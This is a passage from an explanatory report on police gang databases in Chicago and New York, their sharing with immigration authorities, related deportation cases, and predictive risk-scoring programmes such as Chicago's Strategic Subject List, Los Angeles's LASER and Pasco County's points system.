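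The groups must have included people who never sold anything, and police read messages there too. Labelling everyone in a group a drug dealer would have meant relying on association, as Chicago's gang labels sometimes did. Officers avoided that by arresting people over particular sales, although police did not give details of the charges when they announced the arrests.

### Watching posts without making arrests

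Chicago police also monitored people online who were not suspected of selling guns or drugs. On 20 January 2017, the day of President Trump's first inauguration, they used social media to track protests in the city, according to records obtained by the ACLU of Illinois. Between 2014 and 2016 the department had spent more than $135,000 on monitoring software from Geofeedia and another company. Geofeedia lost its access to Twitter, Instagram and Facebook after the ACLU of Northern California reported on its marketing, and Chicago police appear to have stopped using its software.

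Police may have good reasons to follow public posts about a protest, such as planning road closures. The records do not show that this monitoring led to any arrest or gang label. They also do not show what software the department used in 2017, because it did not release the documents the ACLU had requested. The ACLU sued for them in June 2018.

In September 2020, Chicago police expanded this work by setting up the Confidential Analytics Section, whose officers may use fake identities to read accounts that are open only to friends. Block, who directs the ACLU of Illinois's project on policing, found that department rules do not require police to record or report how many social-media searches they make. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot tell how often a search leads to an arrest, or how often police read the posts of someone who has done nothing wrong.

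## How accurate are gang records, and who else uses them?

The men who sued in Chicago said police had wrongly labelled them gang members, but a few lawsuits can't show how common such mistakes are. City watchdogs in Chicago and New York examined the records in bulk and found plenty of careless record-keeping, but neither measured what share of the people listed were in a gang. Careless records also do harm outside the police department, because hundreds of other agencies can read them and some keep copies.

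### Chicago's 2019 review

Joseph Ferguson, then Chicago's inspector general, published a review of the city's police gang data in April 2019. His staff read department policies, watched gang training at the police academy, interviewed officers of different ranks, and analyzed gang information in arrest reports. They found 134,242 people listed as gang members, about 95 per cent of them Black or Latino, according to WTTW News' *Police Oversight Board Votes to Permanently Scrap New Chicago Gang Database* (2023). Black and Latino people make up about three-fifths of Chicago's population.

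The racial gap alone does not prove that the labels were wrong, because gangs are more common in some neighbourhoods than others. But officers who labelled people by the block they lived on would produce the same gap, regardless of who had actually joined a gang. The inspector general's staff did not investigate a sample of the people listed, which would be necessary to tell these explanations apart.

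Some entries could not be right. Police had recorded 80 people as being 0 years old and more than 900 as having more than one gender, according to ProPublica. An earlier set of 128,000 entries obtained by its reporter included 15 people listed as over 100. These errors affect fewer than one entry in a hundred, and someone whose birth date was mistyped may still be in a gang, but they show that nobody was running even simple checks. Such checks would still miss believable mistakes, such as an entry for a 19-year-old who lives in a gang's neighbourhood but never joined.

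A larger problem was that 11 per cent of the entries, about 15,000, did not name a gang. Nobody can confirm or refute a label like that, and it is of little use for working out which group might retaliate after a shooting.

The records also kept old labels, including one that police had given a nine-year-old child 19 years earlier. Officers labelled most of the 134,242 people when arresting them for misdemeanours or petty offences. They labelled thousands of others without arresting them, often on forms they filled in during street stops. Nobody had to verify these identifications or check that an entry referred to the right person when several people shared a name. Police did not tell people they were listed, and there was no way to appeal. Ferguson concluded that the department could not be sure all its gang labels were accurate and current.

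### A million look-ups

From 2009 to 2018, 337 outside agencies searched Chicago's gang data more than a million times, which was more than a third of all searches. More than 500 had access, and the police department could not give the inspector general a complete list of them. Its only limit on how they used the data was that it had to be for "law enforcement purposes".

Federal immigration authorities made more than 32,000 of the searches, an average of nearly nine a day. Some of the totals may be too high. The Daily Line (2019) reported that Chicago's public schools ranked third among outside users but denied using the gang data. A police spokesman said the tracking system also counted searches for other records, such as school safety plans. This could also have inflated the immigration figure, although immigration agents have less reason to look up school safety plans.

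A search also does not mean that an agent found a gang label or acted on it. Ferguson's figures show how easily agents could use the data, but not how many people they detained because of it. The best evidence of such detentions comes from individual cases. In 2017, for example, immigration agents arrested Wilmer Catalan-Ramirez after Chicago police told them he was affiliated with a gang.

### How Chicago's database ended

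Eddie Johnson, the police superintendent, agreed with most of the report's findings. He promised clearer standards, better training, regular audits and a way to appeal, although people would have to fill in the paperwork at police headquarters. He refused to delete all the old records. Ferguson had also recommended that the department evaluate whether the database helped to reduce violence, but Johnson replied that the department did "not concur that a public evaluation is necessary".

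That refusal matters because police defended the database as a way to prevent violence. In 2021 Thomas Mills, a former deputy chief, told city councillors that officers needed to know people's gang affiliations to prevent retaliation and "get ahead of the next crime". Anthony Driver, who led the commission that later blocked the replacement, said there was no evidence that the database had ever made Chicago safer. Police had produced none, but without an evaluation nobody could show that the database had not helped either.

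The department planned to replace its scattered records with one new system, the Criminal Enterprise Information System. In March 2021 the Chicago Office of Inspector General reported in a follow-up review, *OIG Finds That CPD Has Made Minimal Progress*, that police had done little to build the system, had not clearly explained its purpose, and were still using the old data. That November the City Council gave the Chicago Police Board, a civilian body, the power to remove people from the database. But people would have had to visit a police building or a city clerk's office to find out whether they were in it.

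While they worked on the new system, officials tried to verify the old names before moving them across. By December 2022, after more than three years on the problem, police had cut the old list to 35,091 people and put 1,074 in the new one. That is fewer than 1 in 100 of the people Ferguson's staff had counted. It is not an error rate, because the checking was unfinished and some people may have dropped off because their records were old.

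A change in how the department writes its rules ended the database. The Community Commission for Public Safety and Accountability (CCPSA), a civilian oversight body, can review and approve the department's General Orders, which govern its core functions, but not its Special Orders, which cover particular programmes. The CCPSA pointed out that police had drafted the new gang system as a Special Order, which put it outside the commission's authority. The commission therefore proposed that any rule on collecting, using or sharing gang information must be a General Order.

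The interim commission approved the change unanimously on 7 September 2023, and the department put it into effect on 6 November, according to CCPSA's *Department Directives System*. Police could no longer launch the new system without the commission's approval. Mayor Brandon Johnson, who had promised in his campaign to "erase the racist gang database", had taken office that spring.

The vote ended the plan to replace Chicago's gang database, but the amendment covers only how the department makes rules. It does not require police to delete the gang labels in old arrest reports and street-stop forms, or other agencies to delete what they copied. Journalists have nonetheless described the vote as the end of the database.

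### New York's 2025 review

New York's investigators looked more closely at individual files. In April 2023 they made 17 recommendations to the NYPD, which accepted 11, rejected five and said it would consider one. The New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD Reviews NYPD's Response* (2025) covers eight of the 11 accepted recommendations and finds that the NYPD had fully carried out four and partly carried out the other four.

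Of the 531 people whose files the investigators requested, 148 had been added to the list since the NYPD tightened its criteria in October 2023, and 383 had been due for review between 2020 and 2024. The list was still almost entirely Black (70.5 per cent) and Hispanic (28.2 per cent) in June 2024, although those two groups make up about half of the city's population.

New entries showed how much the NYPD relies on social media.

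| Basis for the 148 new entries | People |
|---|---|
| Their own posts alone | 97 |
| Two sources alone | 31 |
| Admission to an officer | 13 |
| Their own posts and sources | 7 |

Officers therefore added two-thirds of these people based on posts alone. Officers' written explanations had become more detailed since 2023, but the investigators reported that the images in the files were too small to see clearly, so they relied on officers' descriptions. The investigators could check that officers had attached evidence, but not whether the posts amounted to an admission, which matters especially for teenagers who copy gang signs or mourn friends online.

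The 31 entries based on two sources were weaker. Six officers wrote all of them, and three of the six wrote 19 that looked copied and pasted, including one that gave the wrong person's name. Sample narratives reprinted by the investigators cite precinct field intelligence officers. The NYPD stopped letting these officers nominate people in 2023, but a colleague in another unit can still propose a name and cite them as a source. The 2023 change is an improvement only if the colleague checks what they say.

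Progress was clearer in the reviews that decide whether someone stays on the list. Before October 2023, officers kept 195 of the 232 people in the sample whose listings they reviewed (84 per cent). They kept 21 because of an active social-media account and 29 because of some contact with police in the previous three years, neither of which is evidence of gang activity. Under the new rules they kept 86 of 146 (59 per cent) and gave a permitted reason for all but one. But nobody attached documents to prove the arrest, probation or custody that justified keeping a name. The same person also signed each form twice, as reporting officer and as supervisor.

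In September 2025, a month after telling the investigators that no review was more than eight days late, the NYPD found another 3,846 entries that its system had not flagged for review when they were due. It then removed 3,478 of them and kept 368.

When reviewed, nine in ten of these forgotten entries no longer met the rules. Police may still have been right to list these people originally, because a former member who had since stayed out of trouble would also be removed. But until September 2025, an officer who searched for any of the 3,478 people removed would have seen them listed as a gang member. These removals account for almost two-thirds of the fall in the database from 13,989 people in June 2024 to 8,563 in October 2025.

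Police had also kept four people from the sample on the list because of arrests that a court had already sealed, though they made those decisions before an October 2023 memorandum ruled this out. They kept another six because of arrests that courts sealed later. The investigators thought police should remove people whose arrests were later sealed if they had no other reason to list them. In January 2026 the NYPD agreed to check every six months for arrests sealed since the last review, and to publish yearly figures on how many people it adds, keeps and removes.

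The NYPD would not let the people listed challenge the records. In 2023 it rejected a recommendation to let minors and their parents appeal. It also rejected a recommendation to adopt a written policy for telling people who asked under the state's freedom of information law whether they were listed. For 53 of the 80 minors among the new entries, officers did not tell the parents, saying this could compromise an investigation. That may be a good reason while the investigation lasts, but the investigators reported no later notification in those cases. Mistakes can then go uncorrected because the people best placed to point them out don't know about them.

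### Copies in other agencies' systems

The NYPD had accepted a recommendation to name the agencies with which it might share information about people in its gang database, but its published policy did not name them. Other departments share gang records through systems that make a label hard to trace. The Intercept's *State Cops Quietly Tag Thousands as Gang Members*, based on a 2025 investigation, found that gang records from at least eight states and large municipalities reach ICE.

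Texas law requires larger cities and counties to keep a gang database or contribute to one. The state combines their entries in a registry called TxGANG, which listed more than 71,000 people in 2022, and uploads the entries to the Gang File of the FBI's National Crime Information Center. Police across the country search the centre's records millions of times a day, and ICE agents can search the Gang File through their case-management software, built by the data company Palantir. An agent in another state may therefore see an FBI entry for someone whom a suburban Texas officer labelled a gang member because of a tattoo.

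New York's state police run their own database of more than 5,100 entries, separate from the NYPD's, and can also send names to the Gang File. Nobody has ever audited it. Virginia law requires officials to upload gang records.

Some places have passed laws to limit this sharing, with mixed results. In 2017, California barred the use of its shared gang database, CalGang, for immigration enforcement. But the state's justice department told The Intercept that the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Office may still share CalGang data with the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department. Users must record why they need the information, and officials audit those records, so the protection depends on users giving honest reasons and auditors catching those who don't.

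Federal officials have also pressed local police to share gang records. In 2013 an employee of an intelligence-sharing centre in Maryland warned police in Washington, D.C., by email that refusing to connect their gang database could affect their funding. Four years later ICE detained a high-school student after receiving an entry from that database that listed him as a self-admitted gang member, which his lawyer denied.

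The Illinois State Police gang file held more than 90,000 entries in 2018, and state police shared it with the FBI's system and directly with the Department of Homeland Security. The direct sharing went on for 17 years before a local public television station exposed it in 2025. The Intercept judged that it probably broke the state's 2017 law limiting cooperation with immigration enforcement. At that time federal agents still had access, nearly two years after Chicago's commission had blocked the city's new database. If the state file also listed someone whom Chicago police had dropped, federal agents could still have seen that person's entry.

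The Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office also obtained Chicago police gang records on about 900 people, WIRED reported in November 2025. Officials wanted to test whether local gang data could feed a federal watchlist and help agents spot gang members at airports and border crossings. An oversight body ordered them to delete the data, but they kept much of it for another seven months, until November 2023.

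This was a small test, and WIRED's report does not show that anyone was stopped because of it. But Ferguson had already warned that Chicago police could not vouch for the accuracy of their records. A traveller flagged at an airport would have had little chance of learning that an old form from a Chicago street stop was the reason, and correcting the form would not have corrected the federal copy.

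### Kilmar Abrego Garcia

Kilmar Abrego Garcia's case shows that a police gang record can keep affecting someone after the database that held it has closed. According to The Intercept, the officer who reported on a 2019 encounter with him at a Home Depot in Maryland relied on an unnamed informant, a hoodie and a Chicago Bulls cap, and described the clothes as "indicative of the Hispanic gang culture". The officer later left the force in disgrace.

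The clothes are almost worthless as evidence, since millions of people wear Bulls caps. The only serious evidence is the informant, who might well have been right if they knew the gang. But nobody outside the police could question the informant, and Abrego Garcia's lawyers pointed out that the report placed him in an MS-13 group from New York, where he had never lived.

Abrego Garcia has always denied belonging to MS-13, and he had no criminal convictions when the government deported him. The government's strongest argument is that an immigration judge accepted the gang claim in 2019, when she denied him bond, and that an appeals board upheld her decision. The judge gave little weight to his clothes and relied on the informant. A detainee in a bond hearing has to show that he is not dangerous, so the government did not have to prove gang membership. Both rulings relied on the same police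 information, so they do not independently confirm it.

Later in 2019, a different immigration judge barred the government from sending Abrego Garcia to El Salvador because a rival gang had threatened him there. The government deported him there anyway on 15 March 2025, and its lawyers admitted in court that this was an administrative error. Officials, including President Trump, still insisted he was a member of MS-13. That April, in *Noem v. Abrego Garcia*, the Supreme Court left in place an order requiring the government to "facilitate" his release from custody in El Salvador, but it did not decide whether he was in the gang.

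The government brought him back in June 2025 to face charges of smuggling migrants, and he pleaded not guilty. In December 2025 Paula Xinis, a federal judge in Maryland, ordered immigration officials to release him. She found that there was no valid order for his removal from the country, but she did not decide whether the 2019 report was true.

### The Venezuelans sent to El Salvador

On the same day, the government flew 238 Venezuelans it accused of belonging to Tren de Aragua to the Terrorism Confinement Center, a huge prison in El Salvador. It deported 137 of them under the Alien Enemies Act, for which officials used the points form described earlier, and the rest under ordinary immigration law.

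CBS News obtained a list of the 238 men and searched court records and news reports in the United States and abroad. It found no criminal record for 75 per cent of them. About 22 per cent had records, mostly for non-violent offences such as theft, and about a dozen had been accused of serious crimes such as murder, rape or kidnapping.

As the government argued, a man without a criminal record may still belong to a gang. An ICE official told a court that many of the men had no US record because they had been in the country only a short time. That explanation is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that any of them was a member. CBS's figures show that, for most of these men, the accusation had to rest on something other than a criminal record, such as tattoos, photographs, contacts or intelligence reports. The figures can't show how many of the accusations were false.

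Francisco Garcia Casique, a Venezuelan barber living in Texas, was one of the men. ICE arrested him in February 2025. According to USA Today, as cited by The Intercept, his entry in a gang database had the wrong photograph and appeared to confuse him with a man whom Dallas police had interviewed about a Mexican gang. ICE agents had direct access to that entry, but it is unclear whether they relied on it. Federal officials insist his deportation was not a mistake. His family says he was never in a gang.

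If agents did use the entry, they could have made the error Ferguson had warned about in Chicago, where nobody had to check that a label belonged to the right person. Being in an FBI system would have made the entry look more reliable without correcting it.

Merwil Gutiérrez Flores was sent to the same prison through a different process. New York police arrested him for possessing a gun in February 2025, and the Bronx district attorney decided not to prosecute. The police then handed him to the FBI, which had told them that federal prosecutors were considering charges, according to a separate report by the New York City Department of Investigation. The FBI promptly transferred him to immigration detention. City law limits what police may do to help immigration agents, but the police had handed him over for a possible criminal case.

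The men spent four months in the prison before El Salvador sent 252 Venezuelans home in July 2025 in exchange for Americans held in Venezuela. In December 2025 James Boasberg, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that the government had denied due process to the 137 men deported under the Alien Enemies Act because it had given them no real chance to contest the accusation. At a hearing, a man like Garcia Casique could have pointed out that the photograph in a file was not of him.

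## How have police turned records into risk scores for individuals?

Chicago police ran the Strategic Subject List, their risk ranking for gun violence, from 2012 to 2019. Researchers led by Miles Wernick at the Illinois Institute of Technology built the models, and federal grants of $3.8 million paid for the work. In the same decade, police in Los Angeles and sheriff's deputies in Pasco County, Florida, ranked people by adding up points.

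### Why police looked at who gets arrested together

Many shootings in American cities are reprisals between people who know one another. CityLab's *How to Uproot a 'Tree of Death'* (2017) describes a series of shootings on Chicago's South Side that began when a young man associated with the Black Disciples was shot in the foot during a dispute with the Gangster Disciples. Days later, someone in a car shot two Gangster Disciples a block away. The next day, the mother of a Black Disciple was shot. Anyone who knew the first victim's friends and enemies could have made a fair guess about who was in danger.

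Andrew Papachristos, a sociologist then at Yale, studied how gun violence follows social ties, and his work inspired the Chicago model. Arrest reports show whom officers arrested together, so researchers can use co-arrests to map part of a social network. The idea is that a person is in more danger the more links they have to people who have died violently.

This could happen because victims' friends retaliate and become targets themselves, or because people who get arrested together have the same enemies and stand on the same corners. A forecast works either way, but a shooting puts the victim's friends in new danger only if the violence spreads between them.

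*Predictions put into practice*, by RAND Corporation researchers Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), allows a rough check of the idea with figures on the 405 homicides in Chicago between March 2013 and March 2014. A "link" here means that police had arrested the person with a homicide victim, or with someone they had arrested with a victim.

| Group | People | Homicide victims in the year | Share killed |
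|---|---|---|---|
| On the Strategic Subject List | 426 | 3 | 0.7% |
| Arrested before, at least one link | 17,754 | 64 | 0.4% |
| Arrested before, no link | 855,527 | 253 | 0.03% |
| No criminal record | About 2 million | 85 | Under 0.01% |

Arrested people with a co-arrest link were about 12 times as likely to be killed as arrested people without one. But 338 of the 405 victims had no link, so a list based on co-arrests would miss most of the people later killed.

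### The first version

The first version of the model had only two inputs, the number of first-degree links and the number of second-degree links a person had to homicide victims over the previous five years. Recent links counted for more. If police arrest Andre and Ben together and someone later kills Ben, Andre has a first-degree link to a victim. If police also arrested Andre with Carl, and Carl with a man who was later killed, Andre has a second-degree link too.

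The researchers fitted a quadratic curve of the form *risk = a + b × links + c × links²*. The squared term made each extra link add more risk than the one before. For people with many links, the curve put the odds of being killed at thousands of times those of the general public. These figures were too unstable to trust, so the researchers capped the multiplier at "500+". The 500 at the top of the later scale probably comes from this cap.

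The only thing a person had done that counted in the calculation was getting arrested with those people. It forecast only who would be killed, not who would kill. Police still treated the people on the list as "persons of interest".

The department sent the first list to its district commanders on 26 March 2013. Each district was supposed to get its 20 highest scorers and everyone else who scored 500 or more, but headquarters staff added and removed names using their own intelligence. Commanders got almost no instructions. Officers in seven of the 22 districts went looking for the people listed. In ten districts they made contact only if they came across them, and the rest did some of both. The RAND researchers sat in on 48 presentations at the department's crime-review meetings, and in more than two-thirds of them nobody mentioned the list.

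One of the 426 was Robert McDaniel, who lived on the West Side and whose only conviction was for a misdemeanour. According to the Chicago Tribune, a police commander came to his home in the summer of 2013 and warned him not to commit any more crimes. McDaniel was offended, and he worried that neighbours who had seen the visit would take him for an informer. A visit meant to protect someone could put him in danger if people in his neighbourhood punish informers.

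### What the RAND evaluation found

Saunders and her colleagues studied whether being on the list changed what happened to people. The department would not assign people to the list at random, which would have been the best test. But many people with high scores had been left off, because some districts had few high scorers and listed people with lower scores, while headquarters staff removed some of the highest scorers.

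The researchers built a comparison group from these unlisted people, giving more weight to those who most resembled the listed people in age, race, arrest history and past contact with police. After weighting, the group was equivalent to 273 people. The listed people still had somewhat higher scores and more second-degree links, so the researchers adjusted for those differences too. They then followed both groups for a year.

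| Outcome within a year | Likelihood for listed people, relative to the comparison group | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Homicide victim | 1.04 | No |
| Shooting victim | 0.80 | No |
| Arrest for murder | 1.57 | No |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 | Yes |
| Any arrest | 1.22 | No |
| At least one police contact card | 1.48 | Yes |

The list did not measurably protect the people on it. They had more recorded encounters with police and more arrests for shootings than a matched group, but not significantly more arrests overall. The finding on shootings is based on very few arrests, nine among the listed people and five in the matched group.

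The explanation police gave the researchers was that detectives looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. The researchers thought the programme might therefore have "improved justice" by catching more of the people responsible. That would be true if the nine had fired the shots, but the study counted arrests and did not follow the cases to court. As with the 2016 raids, arresting people from a list does not show that the list was right. The researchers also found no evidence that police attention had provoked more shootings, but the date of the shooting was missing for four of the nine arrests.

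City-wide, there were about four fewer homicides a month after the list was introduced. To test whether the list was the reason, the researchers reran the analysis using each month from October 2012 to March 2013 as a false, earlier start date. The fall was at least as large for every false date, so homicides had been declining before the list existed.

The study has limits that weaken it as evidence against the police programme. Only three homicides occurred among the 426, so even a halving of the danger would have been hard to detect. The researchers also doubted that telling officers to make contact was a prevention strategy, so the results are little guide to what a well-run programme might achieve. CEBCP's *Individuals*, a database of policing studies at George Mason University, rates the evaluation as rigorous and records no evidence of an effect.

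Chicago police replied that the study was out of date, according to Bryan in *CPD's 'Heat List' Should Be More Transparent, Police Researcher Says*. They had a point, since they were already using the fifth version of the model when the study appeared. But the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that neither the department nor RAND had evaluated versions two to five, which left the study police had dismissed as the only test of the programme.

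### What went into the later scores

The later versions forecast whether a person would be a "party to violence", meaning the victim or the offender in a shooting, within the next 18 months. Version 5 used eight attributes: age at latest arrest, times shot, times assaulted, arrests for violent offences, arrests for illegal weapons, drug arrests, gang affiliation, and whether the person's involvement in crime was rising or falling. Scores ran from 0 to 500.

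Anyone arrested at least once in the previous four years got a score, even for a minor offence such as speeding. Victims whom police had never arrested, including people who had been shot, got none because they had no identification number in the system. The model counted arrests rather than convictions, so an arrest could keep raising someone's score after a court had acquitted them.

Accounts conflict on whether a person's score still depended on whom they had been arrested with. The inspector general's staff did not list co-arrests among the attributes of Version 5, and they criticized training material that still described co-arrests as a factor. But Wernick told South Side Weekly in 2017 that a second step adjusted the scores for people's associations. *Chicago's Criminal Justice Playbook*, a View from the Ground newsletter that summarized the interview, said this step gave a score of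 500 to a young man who had never been arrested for violence or gun possession. The police order on gang violence in force from January 2016, which the ACLU of Illinois (2025) published as a court exhibit, also described a model based on "two degrees of separation" and on violence among a person's criminal associates.

Wernick designed the algorithm, so he should have known whether the second step existed, but the inspector general's staff interviewed him too. If it did exist, anyone who calculated their own score from the eight published attributes could have been far off.

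### The data released in May 2017

In May 2017, after the Chicago Sun-Times fought the police department for the data and won, the city published a version of the file without names. *Police Assign 'Heat Score' To 398,000 People To Track Violence* (Ali, 2017) reported that it contained 398,684 people. Until then, police had talked about a list of some 1,400 people. A spokesman, Anthony Guglielmi, said these were the people with scores of 480 or more.

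The department would not say how much each attribute counted, so journalists worked it out using linear regression for The New York Times' *Inside the Algorithm That Tries to Predict Gun Violence in Chicago* (2017). This method finds the number of points for each attribute that best reproduces the published scores. Their formula predicted the scores very accurately, which suggests that any adjustment for associates made little difference to most people's scores, although it could have made a large difference to a few.

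| Attribute | Estimated effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Each assault or battery suffered | +34 |
| Each shooting suffered | +17 |
| Each arrest for a violent offence | +15 |
| Rising trend in criminal activity | +14 |
| Each arrest for an illegal weapon | +12 |
| Each drug arrest | +5 |
| Gang affiliation | +4 |
| Each additional ten years of age | −41 |

Being young and having been a victim raised a person's score the most. Nobody over 30 scored 480 or higher. A police gang label added about as many points as being one year younger. For a teenager, having been beaten up once added eight times as many points as the gang label.

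Police had described the list differently. In the Associated Press's *Chicago police department defends use of watch list* (2017), Guglielmi said people with no gun arrests could still be at high risk because they were gang members, had been shot or had drug arrests. By the newspaper's estimates, gang membership and drug arrests were the two attributes that mattered least. According to the same story, the Sun-Times found that 20 of the 153 people with the highest scores had never been arrested for a gun crime or a violent crime. Their scores are less surprising if being a victim counted for so much.

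Superintendent Eddie Johnson had said that about 1,400 people were responsible for much of the city's violence, but that figure did not fit the data either. The Times found that the 1,400 highest scores started at 429, so fewer than 1,400 people can have reached 480. The top 1,400 were involved in less than 20 per cent of the city's gun violence in 2016. That is a lot for such a small group, but most shootings involved other people.

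The scores did identify people in danger. More than a third of those with a score of 500 were involved in a shooting or murder in 2016. That figure slightly overstates how well the scores predicted violence, because the file included data up to the end of July 2016 and being shot raised a person's score. The Times put that effect at around 20 points and thought it too small to change the overall finding. Wernick said that about a third of the top 400 would be involved in a shooting within 18 months. An earlier figure from his team was 29 per cent.

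If he was right, about two-thirds of even the highest scorers would not be involved in a shooting. Those odds are enough to justify offering someone a job or help moving house, but they would be poor grounds for an arrest because the model did not distinguish likely shooters from likely victims.

### The gang label in the file

Police had marked 16.3 per cent of the people in the file, nearly 65,000, as gang members. The Times suggested that the label predicted little because so many people had it. The label may instead have added little information beyond a person's age and arrests. Careless labelling could also have made it less predictive, since many of the city's gang records did not name a gang.

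Wernick dropped gang affiliation and drug arrests from the next version of the model. The published file still included the gang column, which gave outsiders their first detailed view of whom police had labelled. Researchers and community organizations at the University of Illinois at Chicago analyzed it in the Policing in Chicago Research Group's *Chicago Gang Database* (2017) and reported that 67.5 per cent of the labelled people had never been arrested for a violent offence or an illegal weapon, and that 20.9 per cent had not been arrested for drugs either. "Never" may be too strong, because the City of Chicago's *Strategic Subject List* page describes the file as covering arrests from August 2012 to July 2016, so earlier arrests might be missing.

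Officers kept seeing scores that included the gang label after it was dropped from the model. Police said the scores were recalculated every day, according to Upturn (2017), a research group that studies technology and justice. But the inspector general found that nobody had updated them between August 2016 and January 2019, when the new version came into use. During that period, a person's score stayed the same even if they kept out of trouble, and people first arrested in 2017 had no score.

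Officers also misunderstood what a score meant. One district commander told the inspector general's staff that about 95 per cent of the people with scores were gang members or associates, and a district intelligence officer thought all of them were. According to the department's own records, about one in six were. A gang label barely raised a person's score, but these officers took any score as a sign of gang membership, even though more than 330,000 people with scores had never been given a gang label.

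### What police did with the scores

Under the department's January 2016 order, district commanders could choose people for the Targeted Repeat-Offender Apprehension and Prosecution programme, in which police and prosecutors worked together to detain and convict them. The order gave ten criteria, including gang affiliation, association with other gang members, having been shot, and being on the Strategic Subject List. This contradicts Guglielmi, who compared the list to a credit score and said police did not use it for enforcement.

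These criteria overlapped. Being shot met one criterion directly and also raised the person's score, which could help to meet another. A gang label also counted on its own and, to a small extent, through the score. A commander could easily have treated one piece of information as two reasons to seek a heavier punishment.

Police also used the scores for "custom notifications", visits in which officers and community workers warned people of their risk and offered them social services. A police directive said that prosecutors would be asked for "the highest possible charges" if the person was arrested again. A young man who scored highly because he had been shot could therefore face harsher charges for a later, minor offence. The score was one of several routes into the programme, and nobody has published how often such cases occurred. The offer of help reached few people. According to Chicago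 Magazine, police completed 558 notifications in 2016, and 26 people came to the follow-up meetings.

From March 2015, officers wrote scores into arrest reports, where any agency with access to the reports could see them. The department also gave scores to the Cook County Sheriff and sometimes to prosecutors, without guidance on how to use them. Its technical staff wrongly told the inspector general's office that no outside agency had access. View from the Ground reported that a score appeared on patrol car computers during stops, and that an officer had to open a second tab to see the reasons for it. Police also used the list to select people for raids, according to KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims*.

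### Why the list ended

In August 2019 the department told the inspector general that it would end the programme, and it did so on 1 November, a month after the federal grant ran out. Police had made no plan to continue without the grant and had not obtained a copy of the algorithm from the institute.

The inspector general's advisory, published the following January, gave other reasons not to revive the list. The scores were out of date, and some relied on bad data. Some records lacked age at latest arrest, the attribute that most affected the score, and others showed people committing crimes after they had died. Officers had little training, and all of them could see the scores. Custom notifications, and the harsher charges that could follow them, continued without the list.

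Researchers have since used Chicago police records to forecast only who will be shot. Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, reported that about 13 per cent of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk were shot within 18 months. They proposed using such forecasts to direct social services rather than police. This approach avoids confusing victims with offenders, as the list did, but the services would still need police records to find the people at risk.

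### Points for "chronic offenders" in Los Angeles

Los Angeles police began Operation LASER in 2011 with federal money. Sarah Brayne, a sociologist, spent two and a half years studying the department and interviewed or observed 75 people. *Big Data Surveillance* (Brayne 2017) describes how officers in one poor, high-crime part of South Los Angeles ranked "chronic offenders". Three officers and a civilian analyst read arrest reports, traffic tickets and other records each day and gave people points.

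| Reason | Points |
|---|---|
| Violent criminal history | 5 |
| Known gang affiliation | 5 |
| Earlier arrest with a handgun | 5 |
| On parole or probation | 5 |
| Each police contact | 1 |

A gang label added 5 points to a person's score, and each card that officers filled in after stopping and talking to someone added one point for that person. The cards also had space to record who else was there. The department loaded them into software from Palantir, with the time and place of each encounter, so that officers could search them later.

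Wernick's team found that gang affiliation added almost nothing to the Chicago forecast. In Los Angeles it counted as much as a history of violence, because officers had chosen the points by judgement instead of fitting them to what later happened. Each police stop also added a point, even if the person had committed no crime. A man with no record whom officers stopped ten times would have 10 points, as many as a labelled gang member on probation. One officer told Brayne that a person might get two points in two days, one for jaywalking and one for not using a turn signal. A high total led to more stops, which raised the total further, and Brayne calls this a feedback loop.

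Analysts sent patrol officers bulletins about the highest scorers, listing their descriptions, vehicles and the places they went. The bulletins were for information only, and the people in them were not necessarily wanted for anything. Undercover units watched some of them daily. An officer might greet a man by name without having met him, to let him know that police were watching. Officers told Brayne that the department had adopted points partly for legal reasons, because it did not want to look like it was building a database of gang affiliates.

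The programme was based on the idea that a few people commit most violent crime, and there is good evidence for that. But the ranking was only as good as the signs officers chose. Los Angeles police ended the programme in 2019, after the inspector general for the city's police commission criticized inconsistencies in how officers selected people.

### Repeated visits in Pasco County

The Pasco County Sheriff's Office, north of Tampa, used a similar points system from 2011 under Sheriff Chris Nocco. A Tampa Bay Times investigation published in 2020 found that people gained points for being a suspect and for each arrest, even if prosecutors dropped the charges. They also gained points for appearing in five or more police reports, even as a witness or victim. This was a crude kind of association data, since people could gain points because of crimes around them. Analysts then used their own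 judgement and other intelligence to choose names from the ranking.

Deputies repeatedly visited the homes of people on the list, usually without a warrant or evidence of a new crime. They targeted nearly 1,000 people over five years, at least one in ten of them under 18. They went to the home of Rio Wojtecki, a 15-year-old with one arrest for stealing motorized bicycles, at least 21 times in under five months. Relatives who did not cooperate could be fined for long grass or for missing numbers on a letterbox.

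The sheriff's office credited the programme with a fall in burglaries and thefts. The newspaper found that property crime fell by a similar amount in the largest neighbouring jurisdictions, which did not use the programme, so the visits were probably not the main cause.

Four residents, represented by the Institute for Justice, sued in 2021. They included parents whom deputies had cited or arrested while pursuing their children. The sheriff's office had dropped the programme by December 2024, when it settled for $105,000 and admitted violating the residents' constitutional rights.

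## Why does a model trained on police records repeat past policing?

The scores in Chicago, Los Angeles and Pasco County relied heavily on records that officers write, such as arrests, stops and police reports. A model fitted to these records forecasts what officers will record next. Its forecasts match future crime only if officers find and record offences equally well everywhere, which they don't. When police act on the forecasts, they create new records about the places and people the model picked out, and the model learns from those too.

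### What a police record measures

Police record some offences because the public reports them, as when a shopkeeper calls about a burglary, and others because officers discover them, as when a patrol finds cannabis in someone's pocket. The number of discovered offences depends on how many officers are looking as well as on how many offences happen. If two neighbourhoods have the same amount of drug use but police search ten times as many people in the first, they will record about ten times as many drug offences there.

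Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested this in Oakland, California. They chose drug crime because it can be estimated from health surveys instead of police records. They built a simulated population that matched the city's demographics and used a national survey on drug use to estimate how many drug users lived in each square of a map. The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but in 2010 West Oakland and International Boulevard, two areas with mostly poor and non-white residents, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

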